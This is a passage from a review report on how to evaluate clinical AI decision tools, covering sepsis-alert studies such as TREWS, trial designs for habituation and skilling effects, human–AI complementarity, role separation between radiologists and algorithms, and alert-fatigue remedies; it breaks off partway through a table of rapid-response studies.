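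Limited staff time creates a different kind of spillover. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses research by Boutilier and colleagues in which the measured effect depends on how many staff the researchers recruit and how they assign the treatment. For example, if a hospital team can assess 10 patients a day but 20 would trigger an alert, a trial that shows alerts for half of the 20 lets the team assess everyone flagged. Once the hospital shows all 20 alerts, the team can assess only half of the flagged patients, so the benefit per alert may be much smaller than in the trial.

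Assigning each clinician to one group reduces the first problem but not the second, and colleagues can still influence one another. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole clusters or sites when clinicians share opinions about the tool or compete for intensive care beds. This reduces the effective sample size, because patients on the same ward resemble one another and have the same staff.

### Heeded and ignored alerts in the TREWS study

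Once an alert is in use, the easiest method is to compare patients whose alerts staff answered promptly with patients whose alerts they did not. The main study of the sepsis system TREWS, which Roy Adams and colleagues at Johns Hopkins published in 2022, used this comparison. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 sepsis patients but not for another 2,657. After adjustment for differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alerts were confirmed within three hours.

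Doctors may confirm an alert quickly because they already suspect sepsis and have begun to treat it. The invented figures below describe 1,000 patients with sepsis and an alert that has no effect on anyone.

| | Patients | Deaths | Alert confirmed promptly | Deaths among those confirmed promptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor already suspects sepsis | 500 | 50 (10%) | 400 | 40 |
| Doctor does not suspect it | 500 | 100 (20%) | 200 | 40 |
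| Total | 1,000 | 150 (15%) | 600 | 80 |

Of the 600 patients with prompt confirmation, 13.3% die, compared with 70 of the other 400, or 17.5%. The useless alert therefore seems to lower mortality by about four percentage points.

In *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) showed how a biased comparison can make an alert appear to save lives. Using records from more than 650,000 emergency visits in two health systems, they replaced the model with repeated coin flips, which gave each patient a simulated alert at a random time after arrival. They then put 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L in a "study" group and everyone else in a "control" group. Among patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3% in the study group and 6.4% in the control group in one health system, and 3.6% and 5.1% in the other. No clinician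 had seen the alerts, so they could not have caused the difference, which disappeared when the team adjusted for whether a lactate result was available.

Adams, Henry and Saria (2022), in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*, replied that real clinicians do not behave like this model. In the coin-flip model, every patient in the study group had a lactate result by construction. In the TREWS data, doctors had ordered lactate before the alert for 73.6% of the patients with prompt confirmation and 64.6% of the rest, a much smaller gap. The gap for blood cultures was larger, at 70.1% and 51.4%. When they also adjusted for these orders, the time of day and how busy the unit was, the mortality difference shrank by about a sixth, to 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.5).

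The coin-flip exercise proves that this kind of comparison can produce a large false benefit, but not that it did so for TREWS. The reply makes it less likely that prior suspicion explains the whole difference, though it can't rule that out, because an order is only a rough sign of what a doctor suspects. Both sides have commercial interests. Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded a start-up, Healcisio, and Saria has a leadership position and equity in the company Bayesian Health.

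Even a perfect adjustment would estimate only the benefit of responding promptly to an alert. A hospital deciding whether to install the system needs to know how it would affect all patients, including those whose care slows down because staff are dealing with false alarms.

Researchers can answer that question directly by randomly hiding the alert on some wards. The SCREEN trial did this in five Saudi hospitals with a simple rule-based sepsis alert. According to Critical Care Reviews, it was a stepped-wedge trial, in which wards switch from hidden to visible alerts at randomly chosen times until all can see them. Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* praises the study but asks whether its result would hold in a hospital with entirely different staff. The Saudi hospitals also supported the alerts with training and monitoring, so the trial measured the combined effect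 of the alerts and that support.

### Four effects of repeated use

Most trials report a single effect, as though clinicians respond to a tool the same way on the first day and six months later. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed (18.6%) examined how the effect changes with repeated use or what remains after the tool is gone. An AI tool did most of the screening and data extraction, and one person corrected its classification of this item for 36 trials, so the count is probably approximate. Researchers still clearly neglect these questions, since every trial gave at least one person the algorithm's help more than once.

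They propose four effects instead. Let A(past, now) be clinicians' average accuracy in a given month, where "past" is whether they have always or never had the tool until then, and "now" is whether its advice is on or off for the current decision. Suppose clinicians who have never had the tool are right in 80% of cases without it and 88% when they first use it. Clinicians who have used it for six months are right in 84% of cases with it and 76% if the hospital withdraws it.

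| Effect | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global | A(always, on) − A(never, off) | 84 − 80 = +4 |
| Immediate | A(never, on) − A(never, off) | 88 − 80 = +8 |
| Habituation | A(always, on) − A(never, on) | 84 − 88 = −4 |
| Skilling | A(always, off) − A(never, off) | 76 − 80 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that reported only the +4 would not show that the tool had lost half its initial benefit, or that clinicians would perform worse than they did before they had it if it failed. If first use instead caused a loss and habituation a gain, the hospital might avoid the early harm by letting staff practise before they use the tool on patients.

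All four results must refer to the same month. Suppose a hospital measured the 80% and 88% in January and the 84% and 76% in July, and July's patients were harder to diagnose. If clinicians new to the tool would have scored 76% without it and 84% with it in July, the global and immediate effects are both +8 points, and the habituation and skilling effects are zero. The four measured accuracies are the same as before, but the whole decline comes from the change in patients. The Polish colonoscopy study could not rule this out.

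The habituation effect also doesn't show why a benefit shrank. Suppose the tool alone is right in 84 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and its advice could correct a clinician in 16 cases and mislead them in 12.

| | Correct advice accepted, of 16 | Wrong advice accepted, of 12 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 12 | 4 | 80 + 12 − 4 = 88% |
| Later, if clinicians ignore most advice | 5 | 1 | 80 + 5 − 1 = 84% |
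| Later, if clinicians copy all advice | 16 | 12 | 80 + 16 − 12 = 84% |

Habituation causes a four-point loss in both later cases, but a campaign to increase staff trust in the tool would help in only one of them. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find the cause. Counting how often clinicians accept right and wrong advice would also distinguish the two cases, if someone can establish which advice was right.

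### The stepped double wedge design

To estimate all four effects, a trial needs clinicians with different histories of using the tool in the same month. Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double wedge design provides them by randomly assigning some clinicians to start using the tool at different times and others to stop. A four-month trial with this design has eight groups.

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
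|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | on | on | on | on |
| B | on | on | on | off |
| C | on | on | off | off |
| D | on | off | off | off |
| E | off | on | on | on |
| F | off | off | on | on |
| G | off | off | off | on |
| H | off | off | off | off |

In month three, groups A and B have always had the tool, G and H have never had it, F is using it for the first time, and C has just lost it. Comparing A and B with G and H gives the global effect, and comparing F with G and H gives the immediate effect. Comparing A and B with F gives habituation, and comparing C with G and H gives the skilling effect. Because all of these comparisons use the same month, a change in the season or the patients affects every group.

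An ordinary stepped-wedge trial, such as SCREEN, has only staggered starts. It can't measure what happens when clinicians lose the tool.

The double wedge uses participants inefficiently if a hospital cares only about the global effect. Wang and Baiocchi derive the group sizes that minimize the largest possible error. For 100 clinicians and four months, their formula gives about 18 who never have the tool, 15 who always have it, and roughly 8 to 15 in each of the other groups. In month four, only about 33 of the 100 would count toward the global effect. If the trial instead gave half of the clinicians the tool throughout and the other half no tool, all 100 would count.

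A common alternative is to randomise each decision, so that a clinician sees the advice for some patients and not for others. This makes good use of a small number of clinicians, because each serves as their own comparison. But the estimate is biased if seeing advice changes how clinicians handle later cases, because no clinician in the trial sees as much advice as they would after a full rollout.

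Suppose that long use of a tool for every patient makes clinicians 20 percentage points more likely to agree with its advice. Clinicians who see the advice for only half of their patients might then become 10 points more likely to agree. If the tool is right 90% of the time, each extra agreement fixes an error nine times out of ten and creates one the rest of the time. The trial would therefore underestimate the tool's eventual benefit by

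10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 percentage points.

Wang and Baiocchi call this model "automation bias", although the growing agreement in it improves overall accuracy. The model assumes that the tool is as accurate when the clinician disagrees with it as when the clinician agrees, which is generous to the tool. In the earlier example, where the clinician was right in 75% of cases and the algorithm in 80%, the algorithm was right in only 57% of their disagreements. With that figure, the underestimate would be 1.4 points.

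In a trial that randomises which decisions come with an alert, clinicians who see half of the alerts tire of them less than they would if they saw them all. This makes the tool look better than it will be after rollout. Clinicians may also learn over time which advice to trust, and the trial would underestimate that benefit because they get less practice.

An unbiased estimate can be further from the truth than a biased one if it is very imprecise. In simulations of growing agreement, the double wedge needed more than about 175 clinicians to estimate the global effect with a smaller typical error than randomised decisions when full exposure raised agreement by 20 points. It needed more than about 3,700 when full exposure raised agreement by five points. Few hospitals have that many clinicians using one tool. The main reason to choose the double wedge is therefore to measure habituation and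 skilling, which randomised decisions can't measure without strong assumptions. For a small trial of the global effect, it would be better to assign each clinician to one group throughout.

### Comparing clinician, algorithm and both

To count mistakes, researchers need to know what the right decision was, but treatment can hide it. If a doctor gives antibiotics and the patient recovers, nobody knows whether the patient would have recovered without them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe.

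*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial solution. It defines a false negative as a case where the decision-maker doesn't act and a bad outcome follows, and a false positive as one where the decision-maker acts although nothing bad would have happened otherwise. Researchers can observe false negatives but not false positives. If they assign the advice at random, however, the share of people who would have been fine without action should be the same in the groups with and without advice.

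Suppose doctors decide whether to treat 1,000 patients without a tool and 1,000 similar patients with it.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, got worse (false negatives) | 40 | 25 | −15 |
| Untreated, stayed well | 660 | 655 | −5 |
| Treated | 300 | 320 | +20 |

With the tool, five fewer patients per 1,000 are untreated and well. Both groups should contain the same number of patients who would stay well without treatment, so the tool must have added five unnecessary treatments. It also prevented 15 missed cases, so wrong decisions fell by 15 − 5 = 10 per 1,000. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many of the 300 or 320 treatments were unnecessary. The tool is worthwhile unless an unnecessary treatment is more than three times as harmful as a missed case.

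The same data give only a range for the error rate of the algorithm acting alone. Suppose that, in every 1,000 patients, the algorithm would have left untreated 50 whom doctors treated. On these 50, the algorithm would have made 50 more errors than the doctors if all of them would have got worse without treatment, and 50 fewer if none would have. The range is narrow when doctors and the algorithm mostly agree.

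Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge decided whether to require cash bail. The court randomly gave or withheld a risk-scoring tool's recommendation. The judge disagreed with the tool in 30% of the cases where the recommendation was withheld and 24% of those where it was given, but seeing it did not significantly reduce the judge's mistakes. Following the tool alone would have meant requiring bail more often for people who would not have offended. Ben-Michael and colleagues use these interim data mainly to illustrate the method.

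The method requires that the tool affect the outcome only through the decision, and that advice in one case not influence the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make the second condition more plausible, but a doctor who uses a tool every day will probably violate it. Wang and Baiocchi's design drops the second condition.

The method's definition of a mistake is also a problem in medicine, because it counts treating a patient who would otherwise get worse as correct, even if the treatment does nothing. An alert for kidney injury could improve doctors' decisions by this measure without helping any patients. Imai's earlier framework distinguishes cases in which acting would prevent the bad outcome from cases in which the outcome would happen anyway, but it needs stronger assumptions.

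### What to record once a tool is live

A hospital that has already installed a tool can't always run a trial, but it can collect better data than an override rate.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | Experts review a random sample of alerts without knowing how staff responded | Correct alerts about problems that staff already knew of |
| Alerts per shift | Count alerts from all tools for each clinician, including repeats | How long each alert takes |
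| Time to respond | Record the time to the first relevant action as well as to the click | Whether a fast response was careful |
| Inappropriate overrides | Experts review a random sample of overrides | Good reasons that nobody wrote down |
| Acceptance of right advice | Calculate it only for advice that experts judge right | Agreement that would have occurred without the tool |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Calculate it only for advice that experts judge wrong | Errors where the tool gave no advice |
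| Patient outcomes | Compare with randomly chosen wards where the output is hidden | Effects too small for the sample |

Published figures for TREWS show why studies need several measures. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 53% within an hour. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. If all of these judgments were right, the positive predictive value was between 34% and 45%, depending on how many of the unevaluated alerts were correct. But the clinicians had seen the alert before they judged whether the patient had sepsis, which could have influenced them, so the 38% partly measures their acceptance of the alerts.

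These measures also need a baseline from the first weeks of use. Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses, which a hospital can't detect without that baseline. Experts should examine some of the patients in person, because in the Nigerian study, physicians who read notes disagreed widely with physicians who saw the patient.

How often clinicians accept wrong advice is the hardest measure to estimate for an accurate tool, because such advice is rare. If 5% of a tool's advice is wrong, a random sample of 1,000 recommendations contains about 50 wrong ones. If clinicians followed 30 of those, the estimated acceptance rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 74%. A hospital can get a more precise estimate by reviewing more of the doubtful cases, such as those where a second algorithm disagrees with the tool. It also has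 to review some patients for whom the tool gave no alert, or it will miss errors of omission.

Even a large hospital has too few patients to measure effects on rare outcomes. To detect a fall in sepsis deaths from 15% to 13.5%, a trial would need about 8,500 patients in each group, and more if it randomised wards rather than individual patients. A finding of no change in mortality at a single hospital is therefore weak evidence about whether the tool works.

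### Influence that acceptance rates miss

An acceptance rate captures the full effect of AI advice only if clinicians who don't follow the advice are unaffected by it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested whether this is true with 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician chose a combination of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) in four to six difficult sepsis cases, one of them without AI. Five experts had already scored every possible combination, and a choice counted as optimal if no other option for that patient scored higher.

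In an earlier standalone test on the records of 6,928 past patients, the model's recommendations were associated with better estimated results than the original doctors' treatments, except in some kinds of complex case. The test gave more weight to patients whose treatment matched the model's advice, so it depended on accounting for other differences between patients, as the TREWS comparison did.

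Physicians saw the model's single recommended treatment, a few options to consider or a few options to avoid.

| | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a recommended treatment chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of cases, whereas physicians without AI chose it in 8.0%. Some who saw the recommendation but did not follow it exactly seem to have adapted it, which a measure of exact acceptance would count as ignoring the model. Sivaraman and colleagues call a plan "adjacent" if it matches the recommendation on either fluids or vasopressors and is one step away on the other. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of physicians who saw it chose an adjacent plan, compared with 25.5% of those without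 AI, and these plans were optimal much more often than plans further away. In one case, the share who gave a vasopressor without fluids rose by 18 percentage points, although the model had not recommended that plan.

A few participants said that the advice made them think again. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Such effects could improve a decision even when the physician rejects the advice entirely, but the rejection would count as a failure if the study measured success by acceptance rate.

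The evidence for this is suggestive. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose optimally 56.3% of the time, far more often than if they had always followed it. But physicians without AI chose optimally 47.1% of the time, so ignoring the recommendation would have achieved most of that improvement. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.077), as could the increase in adjacent plans under poor advice (p = 0.09), which the team decided to analyze only after collecting the data. The clearest result is that showing physicians a recommended treatment led to better choices than showing them options to avoid.

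Acceptance rates can also overstate a tool's influence. Suppose clinicians agree with a tool in 80% of cases but would have agreed in 60% without seeing its advice. Wang and Baiocchi call a decision "yielding" if the clinician agrees with the tool only because its advice is visible. Assuming that seeing the advice never makes a clinician disagree with it, 20% of decisions here are yielding. If accuracy rose by four percentage points overall, it rose by 4 ÷ 0.20 = 20 points among those decisions.

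That calculation works for yes-or-no decisions, because a clinician who still disagrees with the advice has not changed their decision. It fails for a choice among 14 treatments, because the advice can move a physician from one plan to another that also differs from the recommendation. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing everything clinicians do when the advice is visible with what they do when it is hidden, instead of counting how often they match the advice.

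### A trial to separate fatigue, time pressure and misplaced reliance

No study described so far varies the number of alerts, the time available and the quality of the advice together. A trial on 40 hospital wards could vary all three for a sepsis alert.

Half of the wards, chosen at random, would show the alert from the first month. The others would record it without showing it to clinicians for six months, then switch it on. In half of the wards in each group, also chosen at random, the hospital would suppress low-value alerts from other tools. Every ward would get an extra doctor on randomly chosen shifts. Experts who did not know the ward's group would judge whether each sampled patient needed action, and would examine some patients in person. Twice during the trial, clinicians would work through written cases containing deliberately wrong advice.

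Each problem would produce a different pattern. The figures below are invented and describe wards that have the alert from the start. Every column except the last shows the share of necessary actions that staff take.

| Main problem | Month 1 | Month 7 | Month 7, extra doctor | Month 7, fewer other alerts | Wrong advice followed in written cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | 80% | 50% | 52% | 75% | 10% |
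| Time pressure | 50% | 50% | 75% | 55% | 10% |
| Under-reliance | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% |

Alert fatigue builds up over months and hardly improves on a single well-staffed shift, whereas time pressure is present from the start and eases as soon as clinicians get help. More time or fewer alerts would do little to reduce under-reliance. Over-reliance looks like success as long as the AI's advice is right, so the trial needs written cases in which the advice is wrong.

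If staff on the wards that switch the alert on in month seven take 80% of the necessary actions, while staff on the other wards take 50%, long exposure to this particular alert is probably the cause of the lower rate. If both groups take 50%, staff may be tired of alerts in general, as the Los Angeles study suggests, or something else may have changed on all the wards. Researchers can also use the silent wards during the first six months to measure how often staff would have acted without an alert.

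Real wards would show a mix of these patterns, and some of the comparisons overlap. Removing other alerts both saves time and reduces fatigue, but an improvement in the first week would point to time pressure and a gradual one to fatigue. Doctors who work on several wards would carry habits from one to another, so the hospital would have to record where each doctor had worked. The written cases might also make clinicians more suspicious of the tool on the ward, which is a reason to hold the first session late in the trial.

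A trial with forty wards could detect only large differences. If each ward had 30 patients who needed action in the three months after the silent wards switched on the alert, and 5% of the variation in responses lay between wards, the 600 patients in each half of the trial would provide about as much information as 245 independent patients. The trial could then reliably detect a difference of about 13 percentage points in the share of necessary actions taken. It could therefore detect a gap between 80% on the newly switched-on wards and 50% on the others, but it would have too few patients to show whether the alert prevented deaths.

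## Better alerts, or a different division of work between clinician and algorithm?

If a hospital knows whether its staff are affected by alert fatigue, time pressure or misplaced reliance on the algorithm, it can try to correct the problem. Some researchers would rather assign each case, or each part of a case, to either the clinician or the algorithm, so that clinicians no longer have to weigh the algorithm's advice.

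### What complementarity requires

Complementarity means that clinician and algorithm do better together than either does alone, which is a stricter standard than improving the clinician's performance. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 clearly helped doctors, but the combination did not meet this standard because even the doctors who saw its analysis first scored slightly lower than GPT-4 alone.

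For yes-or-no cases, complementarity depends on how clinicians handle disagreements. Let A be the number of cases that only the algorithm would get right, and C the number that only the clinician would get right. If the clinician rejects a share r of the right advice and a share w of the wrong advice in these cases, the pair beats the algorithm by

(w × C) − (r × A) cases.

When the algorithm is more accurate than the clinician, complementarity therefore requires w/r to exceed A/C. In the counting example at the start of the report, A was 20 and C was 5, so the clinician would have to reject wrong advice more than four times as often as right advice. If a better model got 95 of the 100 cases right instead of 90, with A at 22 and C at 2, the clinician would have to reject wrong advice more than 11 times as often as right advice.

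The averages from the prostate MRI study allow a rough check. In the first 75 cases, only the algorithm was right in about 14 and only the radiologist in about nine, so to beat the algorithm, radiologists had to reject wrong advice at more than 1.5 times the rate at which they rejected right advice. They rejected about 88% of the wrong advice and 74% of the right advice, a ratio of 1.2. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to beat the algorithm. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) derives formal conditions for complementarity and compares them with seven clinical studies, as an illustration rather than a controlled test.

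*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known evidence on how often people and AI achieve complementarity. This meta-analysis covered more than 100 experiments on many kinds of task, most of which used older AI. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when humans outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed humans, as the formula suggests.

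Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents for the search and data extraction. The table gives Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that one average is 2.3 points lower than the other.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
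|---|---|---|
| Combination compared with humans alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is informative. But only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer one come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and leaving out outlying experiments shrinks the effect from −0.35 to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly biased against combinations, because each is compared with whichever of the human or AI did better in that experiment. Even if the two are equally good, one will come out ahead by chance. With 50 people per group, this could account for a g of roughly −0.08.

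Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different subtasks, which supports separating the roles. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways.

In medicine, clinicians and AI can do better together than either does alone. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists did better with AI support, and the AI did better with radiologists' support. If the study scored them on the same scale, at least one of these arrangements beat both the radiologists alone and the AI alone, because whichever was better alone improved further with support. In the chest X-ray experiment, a statistical model that combined the radiologists' estimates with the algorithm's predictions was also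 more accurate than the algorithm. The radiologists had useful information to add, but they didn't combine it well with the algorithm's predictions.

### The argument for separate roles

The argument for dividing the work has three premises:

Premise 1: An algorithm working alone often does better than a clinician who has its advice.

Premise 2: The difference comes from how clinicians use the advice.

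Premise 3: Training, better displays and other corrections cannot remove enough of the difference.

Conclusion: Most cases should go either to the clinician or to the algorithm, and few to both.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed dividing work between AI and radiologists in a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, as Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. They call this role separation, which means "assigning them complementary yet separate responsibilities in the diagnostic workflow". In two of their three models, the AI and the radiologist would do successive steps of the same case. In the third, called case allocation, the AI would handle some images, radiologists would handle others, and the two would share the rest, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to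 consider ‘division of labor’*.

The proposal is therefore less absolute than the conclusion above. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which publishes the journal, Rajpurkar also wants new ways to approve such systems, perhaps through independent certification bodies. He said "we're not there yet" with AI that could do the range of tasks a senior trainee handles.

Rajpurkar is a co-author of the chest X-ray experiment, which supplies the most detailed evidence for the argument. Agarwal and colleagues used its data to simulate a hospital that looks at the algorithm's prediction and then chooses one of three routes: the algorithm alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. The hospital picks the route with the lowest total cost:

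total cost = (cost of a missed finding × expected decision loss) + cost of the radiologist's time

Decision loss counts a missed finding as 1 and a false alarm as about 0.5, a ratio the team estimated from the radiologists' choices. A reading costs $10 with or without the algorithm, and the algorithm's prediction is free.

For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the algorithm decides nearly all cases if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a missed finding costs enough, radiologists take part in 51% of cases, usually without the algorithm's prediction. The other 49% take no radiologist time, which saves $4.90 per patient, and decisions are also better than when radiologists read every case.

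Agarwal and colleagues reran the simulation with ideal reasoners in place of real radiologists. Many more cases then went to a person who could see the prediction. But even when each missed finding was assigned a cost of $10,000, the algorithm decided 21% of cases alone, because the ideal reasoner would have made the same decision. So some automation makes sense even if clinicians use advice perfectly, but the case for hiding predictions from them depends on the mistakes they make in using those predictions.

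The saving is probably too optimistic for a real department, because the simulation covers one finding at a time. Even if the algorithm settles one finding, a radiologist who must check for another still has to open the X-ray. If the algorithm could settle each finding without a radiologist in 49% of patients, and its certainty about each finding were independent of the others, radiologists could skip only 24% of X-rays that need checking for two findings and 3% of those that need checking for five. The simulation also assumes that radiologists would read as before if they received only the cases the algorithm couldn't settle. They might expect more disease in those cases and raise more false alarms.

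### How well the first two premises hold

The first premise rests mostly on test cases in which somebody has already gathered the facts. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opacity that could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough would suggest pneumonia, and its absence would make cancer more likely, but the algorithm was given only the X-ray. Radiologists in the experiment did better when they had the patient's history. A newer model could also be given the history, which would remove much of this advantage. But the history would still lack anything nobody had asked the patient about, and a clinician who meets the patient can ask.

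The argument for having software handle some cases alone also fails when the software is weak. In the ALLIANCE trial, the product scored the same alone as the doctors who used it, so dividing the work this way would not have improved the results.

The second premise is true of the X-ray experiment, where the data show both underweighting and double counting. It is much less true of the kidney-injury trials, where alerts led doctors to stop more of the suspect drugs but patients did no better. Letting software stop those drugs automatically would presumably not improve outcomes either. When correct output arrives too late or repeats what staff already know, the remedy is likewise to change the output or its timing.

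### Fewer, clearer and more selective alerts

The third premise depends on how well corrections work, and the most obvious correction is to send fewer alerts. Siru Liu and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center trained a model on two years of records to predict when staff would dismiss an alert, then turned its predictions into suggested rules, such as not recommending breast cancer screening for hospice patients. Of 1,727 suggestions, 96 matched changes that the hospital later made by hand or that clinicians considered good practice. Those 96 would have removed 9.3% of nearly three million alerts.

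A 9% cut would leave a doctor who gets 30 alerts a shift with about 27. In the Los Angeles study of depression alerts, responses fell clearly only among physicians with several times as many recent alerts as their colleagues, so a cut that small would do little for the physicians who get the most alerts. The method also learns from what staff dismiss, even when they are wrong to dismiss it. If everyone on a ward ignores warnings about a dangerous drug interaction, it could recommend removing them. Liu's team reduced this risk by checking suggestions against human judgment, which is also why they kept so few.

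Tiered alerts interrupt clinicians only for the most serious problems. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (2009), by Paterno and colleagues, compared two academic hospitals. Clinicians accepted 29% of interaction alerts at the hospital with tiers, compared with 10% at the hospital without them. For the most severe alerts, acceptance was 100% at the hospital with tiers, because the software did not let clinicians order both drugs, compared with 34% at the other. A forced stop prevents an inappropriate override even if nobody reads the alert, so it is suitable only when the advice is almost never wrong.

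Clinicians tend to prefer optional alerts. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care staff and interviewed 11 of them, using mock alerts. Ten of the 11 preferred alerts they could opt into. But when doctors in Haifa could choose whether to open SHAKED, its use fell by more than half within a month. Three-quarters of those surveyed would trust AI for stable ward patients, but only 44% would for the critically ill, so staff might be least likely to opt in when a patient is in most danger.

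A hospital can also hide predictions that are likely to mislead. In the X-ray experiment, predictions reduced radiologists' error by 9.5 points in a quarter of assessments but raised it in the rest, so the average stayed the same. If software showed predictions only in that quarter, the average error would fall by about 2.4 points (0.251 × 9.5).

This figure is an upper limit, because the software would need the radiologist's own estimate to pick those cases. It could instead use a cruder rule and hide uncertain predictions, since radiologists did worse when the prediction was uncertain. But they would soon learn that a blank space means an uncertain prediction, and might search those images differently, which the X-ray experiment didn't test.

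### A first reading, and training

Many designers make clinicians record an opinion before the advice appears, but the evidence that this helps is weak. In the mammogram study by Pesapane and colleagues, altered AI ratings misled radiologists almost as often when they read the image first as when they saw the rating first. Doctors in Everett's trial scored three points lower when they answered before consulting GPT-4 than when GPT-4 answered first. Answering first may protect clinicians from some wrong advice, but it also makes them reluctant to change their answers.

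A computer could also combine the radiologist's and the algorithm's opinions, each formed independently. The radiologist would report a probability, and a formula would weigh it against the algorithm's and correct for the evidence they share. The statistical model that beat the algorithm in the X-ray experiment worked roughly this way. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people might respond strategically, for example by exaggerating an estimate so that the algorithm's doesn't override it. The clinician would also no longer make the final decision, which some hospitals would find as hard to accept as full automation.

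Training that only provides information has a poor record. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment gave the algorithm's predictions too little weight even after passing a required comprehension test on it. The doctors in Pakistan followed flawed advice despite their course on LLMs. Training may have reduced these errors somewhat, but it didn't eliminate them.

Most clinicians get less than this. Knowable Magazine cites a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association in which more than a quarter of physicians reported no training about AI and 11% reported a lot. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, argues there that doctors need specific knowledge, for instance that a tool is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. Such knowledge seems more useful than an overall accuracy figure, because it helps a radiologist decide which advice to reject.

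Kottler also suggests tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the AI, and speaking to anyone who accepts 99 of 100 results from a tool that is 95% accurate. If five of those results are wrong, the radiologist has accepted at least four of them. The check would miss a radiologist who accepts 95 results but rejects five correct ones.

The more successful corrections changed several things at once. At Penda, faster software, coaching and feedback halved the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. Everett's redesigned GPT-4 tool closed most of the gap found in the 2024 trial. The third premise is therefore too strong as a general claim, though nobody has shown that corrections can reliably help clinicians outperform a much better algorithm.

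### Alerts that go straight to a response team

Another fix is to send the software's alerts directly to the hospital's rapid response team instead of ward staff. These teams, usually nurses and doctors with intensive care experience, treat patients who deteriorate on ordinary wards. Normally a ward nurse or doctor has to notice the problem and call them. With direct alerts, ward staff no longer have to interpret a score between other tasks, and one group is clearly responsible for responding.

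Thomas Nahass and colleagues tested this at 11 New Jersey hospitals in a study published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the software recalculated Epic's Deterioration Index every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments, and notified the team when a patient reached the highest-risk category. Among the 23,132 high-risk patients studied, deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system, and the odds of death, adjusted for patients' risk, were 18% lower. Team calls rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of stays, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

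The raw figures amount to 24% lower odds, so differences between the patients explain part of the fall. The remaining 18% reduction in odds is still surprisingly large. From a baseline of 23.1%, it means about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, and the team saw about 12 more patients per 100. If the additional calls caused the whole benefit, about one in four of them would have saved a life.

Staff training and alerts in the patient record probably also contributed, and the researchers credit the algorithm and these changes together. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm". Because the study compared patients before and after the change, unrelated improvements in care could also have lowered mortality. The algorithm was not unusually good, since rival scores have been more accurate in outside testing.

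Several other studies point the same way:

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two British ward areas, 2017 | Before and after, automatic notification of the team | Deaths fell from 173 of 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 of 2,263 (6.5%) |
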